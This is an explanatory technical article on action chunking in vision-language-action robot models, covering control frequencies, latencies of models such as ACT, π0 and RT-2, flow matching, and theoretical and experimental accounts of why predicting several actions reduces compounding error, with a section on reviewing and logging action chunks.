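# Action chunking and control frequency in vision-language-action robot models

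## How a robot model's output becomes motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements for a robot. Developers build one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data how images and text relate, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Most current VLAs predict a short sequence of future movements at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out part or all of the chunk before switching to a new one predicted from newer images.

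*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form of chunking in a method called ACT, which taught a pair of low-cost robot arms to slot batteries and open condiment cups. The term comes from psychology, where a chunk is a group of actions that a person stores and performs as one unit. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every large-scale effort to train a robot since 2023 has used chunking.

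Chunks tend to make robots more successful, and they also make up for slow predictions. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) measured 117 to 396 milliseconds (ms) per prediction for four VLAs on a high-end desktop graphics card. A robot that takes 30 commands a second needs one every 33 ms, so a model that produced a single command per prediction would leave the robot idle most of the time. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes chunking as a bridge between slow prediction and fast control.

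### One cycle, from camera to motor

A running example is π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). The model predicts 50 actions per chunk, and several of its robots run at a control frequency of 50 Hz, or 50 actions a second. One chunk therefore describes one second of motion on these robots. The robot executes the first 25 actions, which takes half a second, and the model then predicts a new chunk.

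The cycle begins with an observation. For π0, this consists of the instruction, the robot's current joint angles and two or three current camera images, with no earlier images.

The observation goes to the policy, the learned function that maps observations to actions. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes VLAs that output actions as discrete tokens, as a language model outputs words, from VLAs that generate continuous numbers. π0 generates continuous numbers. It starts with a chunk of random noise and refines it in ten steps into 50 usable actions. It refines all 50 together, so they are ready at the same time. The time this takes, called the inference latency, is 73 ms on a consumer graphics card aboard the robot, or 86 ms when the computer is elsewhere and communicates over Wi-Fi.

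An action is one command for one control step, which at 50 Hz lasts 20 ms. It can specify motor torques, an absolute position for the arm or a small displacement from the arm's current position, each combined with a command to the gripper (slides by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space*, 2026). In ACT, an action is a list of 14 target joint positions, seven for each arm, so a chunk of 50 actions is a grid of 700 numbers.

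The low-level controller, a fast conventional control loop, turns a target position into movement by comparing it with the joint's measured position and driving the motor to close the gap. In ACT, this loop runs inside the motors. The gap also determines force, so a target slightly below a table top makes the robot press on the table. When people demonstrated tasks for ACT, they moved a pair of "leader" arms that a second pair copied. Zhao and colleagues recorded the leaders' positions because the difference between the two pairs determines how hard the robot pushes.

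The prediction horizon, H, is the number of actions in a chunk, 50 in the example. The execution horizon, s, is the number the robot executes before switching to a newer chunk, here 25. Together, the two horizons limit how old the observation behind an executed action can be (Li, Han et al., *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, 2026). Robots commonly execute about half of each chunk. This likely helps them avoid the least accurate actions, since errors grow toward the end of a chunk (*When to Switch*, 2026). Notation varies between papers, and *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) writes K for the prediction horizon and H for the execution horizon.

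While the robot works through its 25 actions, no new image affects what it does, which is called open-loop execution. The low-level controller still receives feedback, but only about the joints, so it can correct an arm that lags behind its target but not a target that has become wrong.

Suppose the cameras capture a cup in front of the robot at time zero. The chunk is ready at 73 ms, and the robot finishes executing its 25 actions at 573 ms. The cameras then supply new images, and the arm holds still for 73 ms until the next chunk starts at 646 ms. If someone slides the cup aside at 100 ms, the arm keeps heading for the old position until 573 ms, and the first corrected movement comes 546 ms after the push. Wen and colleagues call the average time between an image and the actions based on it observation staleness. By their formula, it is 313 ms in this example.

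The robot pauses at the end of each chunk because computing and executing chunks happen in turn. Under asynchronous execution, the computer works on the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measure the inference delay, d, as the number of control steps between an observation and the arrival of the chunk based on it. In the example, d is 3, since 73 ms covers three full steps of 20 ms. Until the new chunk arrives, the robot has to keep executing the old one, so the old chunk's actions for those three steps are committed. The robot then skips the first d actions of the new chunk because their time steps have already passed.

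### Nested loops at different speeds

Many systems have another loop above the one that predicts chunks. *π0.5* (2025), the paper on π0's successor, describes a model that receives a task such as "put away the dishes" and first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". It then predicts a chunk from the subtask and the current observation, without using the original task. If the subtask is wrong, the robot can carry it out perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

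Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, an overview of one robot maker's software, gives the rates of a complete stack:

| Loop | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning for one robot | A goal in words, such as "lift the tote" | Every few seconds to minutes |
| VLA | A chunk of target poses covering 1–2 seconds | 10 Hz |
| Execution of the chunk | One action | 30–50 Hz |
| Whole-body control | Joint commands that also maintain balance | 50 Hz |
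| Compliant motor control | Fast corrections that absorb impacts | 1,000 Hz |

A figure in hertz is hard to interpret without knowing which loop it describes. π0 acts at 50 Hz, but in the example above it receives new images and makes a prediction less than twice a second. The other 48 or so commands each second come from an existing plan. Company announcements often lead with the faster loops. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* gives 200 Hz for a humanoid robot's joint targets and 1,000 Hz for its actuator commands, while a separate system above these loops reasons "slowly" about goals.

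The ratio between loops also determines how many actions from each chunk the robot executes. If each new KinetIQ chunk replaces the previous one as soon as it arrives, the robot executes only three to five of the 30 to 100 actions in each chunk.

### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies come from imitation learning. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records camera images, joint readings and the person's commands. For most of its real tasks, ACT needed 50 such demonstrations, each 8 to 14 seconds long and recorded at 50 Hz; π0 used about 10,000 hours of data from many robots and tasks. In the simplest method, behavioral cloning, training adjusts the policy to predict from each recorded observation what the demonstrator did next. With chunking, the policy predicts the next 50 actions instead of just one. The training objective has no term for collisions,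 breakage or harm to bystanders, so the policy avoids them to the extent that the demonstrators did and that the new situation resembles the recorded ones.

The robot's own errors can break down that resemblance. A small mistake puts the arm somewhere no demonstrator's arm ever was, so the next observation is unfamiliar and the next prediction is worse, a process called compounding error. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's own observations can, in the worst case, make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. A ten-second task at 50 Hz has 500 steps. With one error per 10,000 steps, mistakes that did not compound would average 0.05 per task, while the worst case allows 25. Some problems can reach this bound, but errors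 compound less in many real tasks. Zhao and colleagues proposed chunks partly to reduce compounding error, since a robot that executes 25 actions per prediction makes 20 predictions in those ten seconds instead of 500. Lazzati and colleagues find that this explains only part of the benefit.

### Review, logging and interception

A chunk is a plan that exists, if only briefly, before the robot carries it out, which makes it an attractive point for oversight. Oversight can take three forms. In review, a person examines the proposed chunk and approves it before the robot moves. In logging, a recorder stores the chunk for later examination. In interception, a program or a person blocks or changes the chunk before it reaches the motors. The program might be a runtime monitor, which scores the policy's proposed actions, or a safety filter, which alters commands to maintain a constraint such as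 a minimum distance.

Robots differ in whether they have a stage that can intercept the model's commands before they reach the motor controllers. Wang and colleagues' diagram shows a controller with "safety limits" between the action chunk and the robot. Humanoid enforces some hard constraints in its whole-body controller, such as keeping two hands in a fixed position relative to each other while they carry a tote. The robots in the π0.5 experiments had no trajectory planning or collision detection at this stage, and the model's targets went straight to simple motor controllers.

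Whether a chunk suits any of these uses depends on four questions.

In the running example, the first action goes to the motors as soon as the chunk is complete, and the 25th follows 480 ms later. A fast program can do something useful in that time, but a person could review the chunk only if the robot waited. The images behind the chunk would grow older during the wait, so after five seconds the reviewer would be approving a response to a scene five seconds old.

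The robot's motion can differ from the chunk the model predicts. In the example, half of the chunk never runs. In ACT, Zhao and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which averages the predictions that overlapping chunks make for the same control step, so the executed command may not appear in any chunk. *VLASH* (2025) shows how, under asynchronous execution, a robot can carry out a chunk over a later interval than the model planned for. The motors also only approximate their targets, and they do so least accurately when the arm meets resistance.

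It is hard to judge the consequences of an action chunk from its contents. The 700 numbers specify where the joints should go but contain nothing about the cup, the table or the person standing next to it, so the same chunk can be harmless in an empty workspace and dangerous in an occupied one. Even with the camera images, a reviewer would still have to work out what the arm will touch and how hard. One second of motion may also be too short to reveal its purpose. A reach toward a knife looks much the same whether the robot is about to put the knife away or hand it to someone blade first.

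A stored chunk shows what actions the policy output. To establish what the robot did, an investigator also needs to know which actions ran, when they ran and where the joints went. Explaining why the policy output those actions requires the observation it received, and even that may not be enough to reproduce the chunk. π0, for example, starts each chunk from random noise, so the same images can lead to different actions. Humanoid says its software can sample several chunks and choose the one with the shortest predicted time to completion, in which case a log of executed chunks omits the alternatives.

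## What published robot models emit, and how often

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term vision-language-action model. Each query to RT-2 returns a single movement of the gripper, not a chunk of actions as in ACT and π0, so the robot needs another query before it can move again.

### One movement per query

RT-2 writes its movement as text, in eight whole numbers. Three shift the gripper, three rotate it, one sets how far it opens, and one ends the episode when the task is complete. Apart from the stop signal, each number is one of 256 values, because Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each quantity into 256 equal bins. (The sample output in their paper, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", is one number short.)

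These numbers describe a displacement from the gripper's current position, not joint angles. To work out from a log of RT-2's outputs where the gripper was supposed to go, you also need the gripper's measured positions. Brohan and colleagues restrict the model to valid action tokens whenever it controls a robot, so every output is a well-formed command and checking the format alone would never catch a bad one.

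The largest version of RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, too many for a computer on the robot. Brohan and colleagues ran it in a cloud service and queried it over the network, which gave one to three movements a second. A version with 5 billion parameters gave about five. RT-2 uses a new image for every movement, so the smaller version uses about five images a second. π0 outputs movements at 50 Hz but uses at most two new images a second.

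Writing actions as text takes time because a language model produces its tokens one after another. Jung and colleagues timed OpenVLA, an open model that also writes one token per number. A single seven-number action took 210 ms on a desktop graphics card, including 141 ms for the six tokens after the first. At about 23 ms per token, a chunk of 50 such actions would take roughly eight seconds to write but would cover only one second of motion at 50 Hz. A successor, OpenVLA-OFT, produces all eight actions of its chunk in one pass, and its developers report about 26 times as many actions per second.

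ACT also produces its whole chunk in one pass, with a network of only 80 million parameters. It takes no language instructions, so it is not a VLA, and Zhao and colleagues train a separate copy for each task. In their tests, a chunk length of k = 100 worked best. A chunk of that length contains 1,400 joint positions and covers two seconds of motion at 50 Hz. Predicting joint displacements instead of absolute positions gave worse results.

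ACT takes about 10 ms to predict a chunk on a consumer graphics card. This is half of a 20 ms control step, so the robot can get a new chunk at every step.

### Averaging overlapping chunks

ACT combines the overlapping predictions by temporal ensembling, in which the prediction with index i gets the weight

w_i = exp(−m × i),

where i = 0 is the oldest prediction and m is a constant that the developer chooses. The command is the sum of the weighted predictions divided by the sum of the weights.

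Suppose three chunks predict 10, 12 and 14 degrees for one joint, from oldest to newest, and m is 0.1. The weights are then 1, 0.905 and 0.819. Dividing the weighted sum of the predictions (32.3) by the sum of the weights (2.72) gives a command of about 11.9 degrees, which none of the three chunks predicted.

The oldest prediction always gets the largest weight, and a larger m makes the robot slower to respond to new images. Even equal weights would make it fairly slow. With k = 100 and 50 new images a second, each command eventually blends 100 predictions made over the previous two seconds, from images that are about one second old on average. Half a second after someone moves a cup, only a quarter of the predictions in the blend reflect its new position.

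A safety filter for ACT would have to check the averaged command, because the robot never makes the motions in the individual chunks. The averaged command is final only for the current control step.

Black and colleagues tried temporal ensembling early in their work on π0 and dropped it because it hurt performance. They do not explain why it did, but one plausible cause is the randomness in π0's output. ACT has a single random input, which Zhao and colleagues fix at zero when the robot runs, so the same observation always produces the same chunk. π0 starts from new noise each time, so one chunk might approach a cup from the left and the next from the right, and averaging them would send the arm between the two paths.

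### Flow matching

π0 generates its chunks by flow matching, a technique that developers also use to generate images and video. During training, the computer takes a recorded chunk A and a grid of random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. The network receives the mixture, τ and the observation, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk.

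When the robot runs, there is no recorded chunk. The model starts from noise, predicts a direction v, and moves a tenth of the way along it:

A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 × v.

The model repeats this step ten times, each time adding a tenth of the direction the network predicts. If one number in the grid starts at −0.5 and the network predicts a direction of 2 every time, each step adds 0.2 and the number ends at 1.5. In practice, the predicted direction changes as the mixture comes to look more like a particular motion.

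Flow matching suits demonstrations that contain several good ways to do the same thing. A network that learns a single best guess may output a compromise between them, whereas flow matching can produce any one of them, depending on the noise. It also generates long chunks quickly. Of π0's 73 ms, encoding three camera images takes 14 ms, processing the whole observation takes 32 ms, and all ten refinement steps take only 27 ms. The refinement steps are fast because the model processes the observation once and reuses the result.

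### Chunks per robot-hour

π0 controls several kinds of robot, and the size of an action depends on the body. A single UR5e arm with a gripper needs seven numbers, and the largest mobile robot with two arms needs 17. The model always outputs 18 and fills the unused places with zeros. A chunk of 50 actions is therefore a grid of 900 numbers, of which between 350 and 850 mean something.

π0 predicts chunks of 50 actions. On the 50 Hz robots of the running example, it executes 25 actions from each chunk, or half a second. On the UR5e and Franka arms, which run at 20 Hz, it executes 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds. A full chunk covers 2.5 seconds on these slower arms, so about two thirds of it goes unused.

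At these intervals, a model emits 7,200 chunks per hour for a robot running at 50 Hz and 4,500 for one at 20 Hz. If the robot stops for 73 ms before each chunk, as in the running example, the totals fall to about 6,300 and 4,100. For a two-armed robot with 14 numbers per action, 7,200 chunks contain about five million numbers.

At five seconds per chunk, a person would need ten hours to review the 7,200 chunks from one hour of work. In Black and colleagues' evaluation, folding one item of laundry can take up to 15,000 control steps, or 600 chunks. Their training data also includes descriptions of short segments of motion, typically about two seconds long, so even these fine-grained descriptions span about four executed chunks each.

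### Current models

The basic numbers have changed little since π0. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 4.7 billion parameters, compared with π0's 3.3 billion. It predicts 30 actions at 30 Hz for a two-armed robot, so each chunk covers one second, as in π0. It uses five flow-matching steps where π0 uses ten, and takes 80 ms on the same type of graphics card.

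The larger change is that Xiaomi's robot can run asynchronously, with about three committed actions per prediction. The model takes these actions as input so that the new chunk continues smoothly from them. This approach is related to real-time chunking.

Developers also change chunk length from one test to another. Cai and colleagues used chunks of 30 actions on their real robot, 10 on two simulated benchmarks and 4 on a third, so the prediction horizon depends on the setup as much as on the model.

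Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device emits longer chunks. In *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026), it runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, where each chunk covers 1.6 seconds and the robot finishes one chunk before planning the next. If a person steps in front of the robot just after the cameras capture the image for one chunk, the policy cannot adjust its commands for at least 1.6 seconds.

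These chunks give target joint angles for the arms and hands, but only a horizontal velocity and a heading for the lower body. A separate learned controller works out the joint commands that follow that velocity and heading and keep the robot balanced, so a reviewer who saw only the chunk could not tell where the feet would go. Chen and colleagues point out that the same chunk can have different physical outcomes, depending on how well this controller tracks it, on latency and on contact with objects.

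Chen and colleagues judge individual chunks after the robot has executed them. A reward model scores the camera record of each run, and software compares each chunk with others that began from a similar-looking scene. The top 30% get a positive label and the rest a negative one, and the next round of training uses these labels. Some chunks in successful runs get negative labels, and some in failed runs get positive ones. The method depends on the recorded images and on what happened after the chunk began, and someone who has to approve a chunk from its numbers has neither.

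Jung and colleagues independently measured versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 trained for a simulated benchmark. GR00T predicted 16 actions per chunk and π0.5 predicted 10. The longest round trip in an episode, including data transfer and processing, averaged 143 ms for GR00T and 136 ms for π0.5 on a desktop graphics card. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that fits inside a robot, these figures rose to 207 ms and 457 ms. Latency measured on a desktop card can therefore be far lower than latency on a robot's onboard computer.

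The same tests show that chunks with the same number of actions can last for very different times. Jung and colleagues began each new prediction when 10%, 25% or 50% of the current chunk remained, and set the control frequency so that the new chunk would arrive in time. On the desktop card, GR00T's 16 actions lasted 1.7 seconds at the slowest setting and 0.4 seconds at the fastest.

The table brings these setups together. Dashes mark missing figures.

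| Model and setup | Output type | Prediction horizon (H) | Execution horizon (s) | Control frequency | Latency | Motion per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55B | One gripper displacement, as 8 integers | 1 (no chunk) | 1 | 1–3 Hz | About 330–1,000 ms, inferred from the rate | One action every 0.33–1 s |
| RT-2, 5B | Same | 1 (no chunk) | 1 | About 5 Hz | About 200 ms, inferred from the rate | One action every 0.2 s |
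| ACT, k = 100 | 14 absolute joint positions per action | 100 | 1, after averaging | 50 Hz | About 10 ms | 2 s |
| π0, faster robots | 14–17 numbers per action | 50 | 25 | 50 Hz | 73 ms on board, 86 ms off board | 1 s |
| π0, UR5e and Franka | 7–14 numbers per action | 50 | 16 | 20 Hz | 73 ms | 2.5 s |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, real robot | Continuous commands for two arms | 30 | Adjustable | 30 Hz | 80 ms | 1 s |
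| Gemini Robotics On-Device, Unitree G1 | Arm and hand joint angles, body velocity and heading | — | Whole chunk | — | — | 1.6 s |
| GR00T N1.6, simulation | Continuous actions | 16 | Set by the test | 9–37 Hz | 143 ms round trip | 0.4–1.7 s |
| π0.5, simulation | Continuous actions | 10 | Set by the test | 5–25 Hz | 136 ms round trip | 0.4–2 s |

### Two-speed designs

Large vision-language models understand scenes and instructions better than small ones, but they run more slowly. Many developers therefore use a large, slow model to guide a small, fast one by sending it either words or numbers from the large model's internal computation.

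*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) presented a VLA together with an "embodied reasoning" (ER) model, which reasons about the physical world. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output, so this model cannot move a robot by itself. The newest action model is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced in November as the company's most capable VLA (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, the ER model kept track of the overall job while 2.5 controlled a humanoid's arms and hands, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). An ER model's text is easier for a person to review than a grid of joint angles.

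In some models, the vision-language part, or backbone, turns the images and the instruction into a large set of numbers called features, which a person cannot read. A smaller action part then turns the features into movements. π0 has this structure, with about 3 billion parameters in the backbone and 300 million in the action part, but it must run the backbone again for every new chunk.

In a two-speed design, the action part uses the backbone's most recent features without waiting for the next set. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) describes one such system, in which the control rate does not depend on the size of the backbone. Figure's Helix 02 is another two-speed design.

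Suppose the backbone needs 200 ms to produce features and the action part needs 20 ms to produce a command. The action part can then run ten times on one set of features. If it also receives new joint readings each time, it can correct quickly for an arm that has drifted. But if someone moves a cup, the features still place it in its old position, and unless the action part has its own camera input, the robot cannot respond until the backbone produces new features. Each command in such a system depends on observations taken at two different times, and an investigator would need both times to reconstruct what information the model had.

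The benefit of a two-speed design also depends on which part of the model takes longer. In OpenVLA-OFT, the backbone accounts for 99% of the latency and the action part needs only 0.6 ms, so a two-speed design could greatly raise the control rate. In π0.5, Jung and colleagues found that the action part took 75% of the time before they optimised the software. Compiling the code made that part eight times faster, so a software update can move the bottleneck from one part of a model to the other without changing what the model has learned.

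### Missing figures

Published latencies measure different things. π0's 73 ms covers the time from encoding the images to completing the chunk, so it excludes camera and motor delays. Jung and colleagues' round-trip times include sending data to the model and back, and RT-2's rates include the delay of communicating with the cloud. Finding out how soon a robot will react to a person requires measuring the full delay, from camera to motors, on that robot.

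The execution horizon is often harder to find than the prediction horizon. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* treats it as a variable in the main text and gives no value there for the real-robot experiments. But Xiaomi has released the model and the code that runs it, so outsiders can choose a value and time the result.

Closed models give users less access than open ones. Chen and colleagues could adapt Gemini Robotics On-Device only by sending training data to Google and getting back a tuned policy. They could run the policy and time its action chunks, but they could not see its weights or the probabilities it assigns to actions. Customers with this level of access cannot build a runtime monitor that relies on the model's internal signals.

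Reports on commercial trials can omit basic context. Google reported a 96% success rate for the Mercedes-Benz trial, but 凤凰网 notes that it did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving. That rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000.

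## Theory and experiments on why predicting several actions works

Nothing in ACT's training ties its chunks to complete movements, although Zhao and colleagues suggested when they introduced it that a chunk "could correspond to grasping a corner of the candy wrapper" or inserting a battery. The developer fixes the chunk length in advance, and a training chunk can start at any step of a demonstration. A ten-second demonstration at 50 Hz therefore yields about 500 overlapping chunks, most of which begin and end in the middle of a movement. Chunks that matched complete movements would suit a human reviewer, who could then approve or refuse a movement with a purpose and an end.

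A policy might still learn to organise its motion into meaningful pieces, depending partly on why chunks help. A chunk could be a real unit of behaviour if chunks help because certain actions belong together, but otherwise its boundaries may be arbitrary.

### ACT's experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each chunk length, k, and turned off temporal ensembling to keep it from affecting the comparison. They used two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg into a socket, with both human and scripted demonstrations for each. Average success rose from 1% at k = 1 to 44% at k = 100, then declined slightly at k = 200 and k = 400.

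At k = 400, the robot carries out nearly the whole task from a single observation. Performance drops only slightly, probably because the cube and the peg stay where they are until the robot moves them, so the policy has little to react to. Much shorter chunks could work better if a person were reaching into the workspace.

Zhao and colleagues give two main reasons why action chunking improves performance. First, the policy makes fewer predictions, which shortens the effective horizon and gives errors fewer chances to compound. Second, chunking helps with the pauses in human demonstrations. A policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long the arm has already waited, and in some situations the older methods they tested stopped and never moved again. A chunk can include both the pause and the movement that follows it.

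Other researchers have proposed a third reason, that learning to predict several actions gives a network better internal representations. One of ACT's comparisons suggests that this cannot fully explain why chunking helps. Chunking also improved VINN, a method that finds similar images in the stored demonstrations and copies the actions that followed them. VINN has no network that learns to predict actions, so its improvement must come from how the robot executes the actions.

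The same paper reports a small study in which six people operated the robot arms by remote control at 5 Hz and at 50 Hz. On average, threading a zip tie took them 33 seconds at 5 Hz and 20 seconds at 50 Hz, and separating two plastic cups took 16 seconds at 5 Hz and 10 seconds at 50 Hz. Overall, the tasks took 62% longer at the lower frequency.

Six participants are enough to show that the effect exists, because each person worked at both frequencies, in random order, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out, and a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The size of the effect for operators in general is still unknown, since the sample was small and all six were computer science graduate students aged 22 to 25 who had never used this system and had two minutes to practise before each trial. Both tasks also required millimetre precision, and there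 might be no difference in a task like pushing a box across a table.

The study supports sending commands at 50 Hz, but it gives no reason to think that π0's two predictions a second are too few.

### Stability and compounding error

In the bound by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, mistakes grow with the square of a task's length, but errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities such as positions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains when this happens and proves that chunking can prevent it.

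Their explanation depends on stability. Imagine two identical robots that start in slightly different positions, x₁ and x₁′, and receive slightly different commands, u and u′. The system is stable, in the sense the theory uses, if the distance between the robots always satisfies

|x_t − x_t′| ≤ C ρ^(t−1) |x₁ − x₁′| + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) |u_k − u_k′|,

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k = 1 to t − 1, C is a constant of at least 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Because ρ is less than 1, its powers shrink, so the effects of an old difference in position or command fade away. A system that meets this condition without any feedback from the policy is open-loop stable.

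Zhang and colleagues start from a proof by Max Simchowitz and others that a policy trained to copy a demonstrator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system and the demonstrator are both stable. The proof covers policies that choose each action from the current state alone and whose output varies smoothly with that state.

An example with one variable shows how. Let x be the arm's distance from the demonstrated path, in millimetres, and let u be the policy's command:

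x_(t+1) = 0.5 x_t + u_t.

If the policy does nothing, half of any deviation disappears at each step, so the system is open-loop stable. The demonstrator never leaves the path, so every recorded example has x = 0 and u = 0. A policy trained on these examples learns the right command for x = 0 but nothing about other positions. Suppose it learns u = 0.7x, which pushes the arm further from the path. Its error on the demonstrations is zero, so no test on recorded data would reveal the problem.

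Now suppose something knocks the arm 1 mm off the path. A policy that predicts one action at a time gives x_(t+1) = 0.5x_t + 0.7x_t = 1.2x_t, so the deviation grows by 20% at every step.

A policy that predicts chunks has to output the later actions in each one without seeing where the arm has gone. The theory treats this as a simulation in which the policy picks an action, predicts the next position, picks an action for that position, and so on. Suppose the deviation halves at each step of the simulation. If it starts at 1 mm, the five actions in a chunk are 0.7, 0.35, 0.175, 0.0875 and 0.04375. The first is as bad as before, but the later ones shrink, and the arm's own stability corrects the resulting error.

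| Step | Deviation with one action per prediction (mm) | Deviation with five actions per prediction (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 0.004 |

A chunk of ℓ actions multiplies the original deviation by 0.5^ℓ × (1 + 1.4ℓ). This factor is 1.2 for one action, 0.95 for two and 0.25 for five, so two actions are just enough to stop the deviation from growing, and five shrink it quickly.

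The general theorem assumes that the robot is open-loop stable, that a small change in position never causes a disproportionate change in the policy's output, and that the policy is stable in its own implicit simulation. If the robot also executes enough of each chunk, the error over a whole task is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

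The simulation only has to be stable, not accurate. In the example, the policy's prediction is wrong from the first step, since the deviation rises to 1.2 mm instead of falling to 0.5 mm. Zhang and colleagues assume that the simulation is stable, which a developer cannot easily verify for a VLA with billions of parameters.

Open-loop stability is easier to achieve, because a robot arm's low-level controller usually provides it by pulling the joints toward their targets whatever the policy does. Without this stability, chunking can do harm. If the example is changed to x_(t+1) = 1.2x_t + u_t, deviations grow unless the policy corrects them. A 1 mm knock just after the start of a chunk grows to 2.5 mm in five steps and 95 mm in 25. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of failure in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where chunking made performance much worse. On humanoids such as the Unitree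 G1, a separate controller keeps the robot balanced while the chunk runs, which may be part of why chunks work there.

They also tested the theory on a simulated arm that hangs a tool on a frame. They trained several models with different prediction horizons, then varied how many actions the arm executed before the next prediction. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while the number of actions predicted had a smaller effect. The demonstrator was a trained policy that always responded the same way to the same state, and the models received the exact state instead of images, so human pauses and hidden information cannot explain the benefit in this test.

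On this account, a chunk helps because the policy stops responding to its own recent errors long enough for the arm to settle. The chunk therefore doesn't need to contain a complete movement, and it works equally well if it starts halfway through a grasp.

### Acting on older observations

If action chunking helps because the robot ignores recent errors, a robot might get the same benefit without executing chunks. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with delayed policies, which predict a single action at every step from an observation several steps old. A delayed policy makes as many predictions as an ordinary one-step policy, so it does not shorten the horizon, and consecutive actions do not have to come from the same chunk.

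The main test used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A single network, trained to predict 20 actions, was run in different ways. The robot succeeded in 68.9% of attempts when it executed only the first action of each prediction, and in 89.2% when it executed ten actions at a time. Success was higher still, at 94.0%, when it executed one action at a time, each predicted from the observation five steps earlier (a quarter of a second at 20 Hz).

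Predicting several actions works partly because of how people give demonstrations. On held-out recordings, the network predicted a person's action most accurately from the observation ten steps earlier. This suggests that people do not respond only to what is in front of them at that moment, because if they did, the current observation should be at least as informative.

One task, opening the bottom drawer of a cabinet, shows why a delayed policy can predict the demonstrator's actions better than a one-step policy. The demonstrator reaches the handle, holds still for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the one-step policy learns to either wait or pull, each with some probability. The delayed policy uses an older observation, and if the delay is at least as long as the pause, it can predict when to pull from what was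 observed before the pause. At other points in the task, the two policies predicted the demonstrator's actions about equally well.

This supports Zhao and colleagues' point about pauses, but pauses do not fully explain why chunking helps. Across the 90 tasks, chunking did not help much more where older observations made the demonstrator easier to predict. In several tasks, the one-step policy predicted the demonstrator as well as the chunking policy did but failed far more often.

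Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to compounding error. They prove that a one-step policy's loss can grow in proportion to 2^H, where H is the number of steps in the task, not the prediction horizon. For chunks of k actions, the worst case is proportional to (k + 1)^(H/k), and the same bound holds for a delay of k steps. With H = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10³⁰ for the one-step policy and 3 × 10¹⁰ for the other two. Both numbers are far too large to predict real failure rates, so only the comparison is informative. For robots that receive absolute target positions, as ACT's do, the loss grows more slowly, roughly as H² for one-step policies and H²/k for chunked and delayed ones.

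This is because an older observation comes from a time when the robot had made fewer mistakes, so it looks more like the demonstrations. In the one-variable example, consider a policy that always uses the fifth action of a chunk, which it predicted four steps earlier. For each millimetre of deviation at that earlier step, the policy responds with a push of only 0.044 mm, instead of 0.7 mm, and the arm's own stability easily offsets a push that small.

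This partly agrees with Zhang and colleagues. Both papers find that stability matters and that acting on every new observation can make errors grow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that executing several actions without feedback is essential. They are right that predicting a chunk and using only its first action does not remove the problem, but they do not compare against a delayed policy, which avoids it in another way. ACT's earlier results with temporal ensembling also suggested that execution without feedback may not be essential. The robot makes a new prediction at every step, so the horizon is no shorter than for a one-step policy, yet ACT's best success rate rose by 3.3 percentage points.

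Lazzati and colleagues also tested whether training on chunks produces better representations. A network trained on chunks did better than one trained on single actions when both executed one action from the current observation. But a network trained to predict a single delayed action did about as well as one trained on chunks and run with the same delay.

### Random delays

Delayed policies did not always match action chunking. Lazzati and colleagues repeated the comparison on four harder tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark. The table shows success rates in percent.

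| Test | One action, current observation | Chunk of ten actions | One action, fixed delay | One action, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
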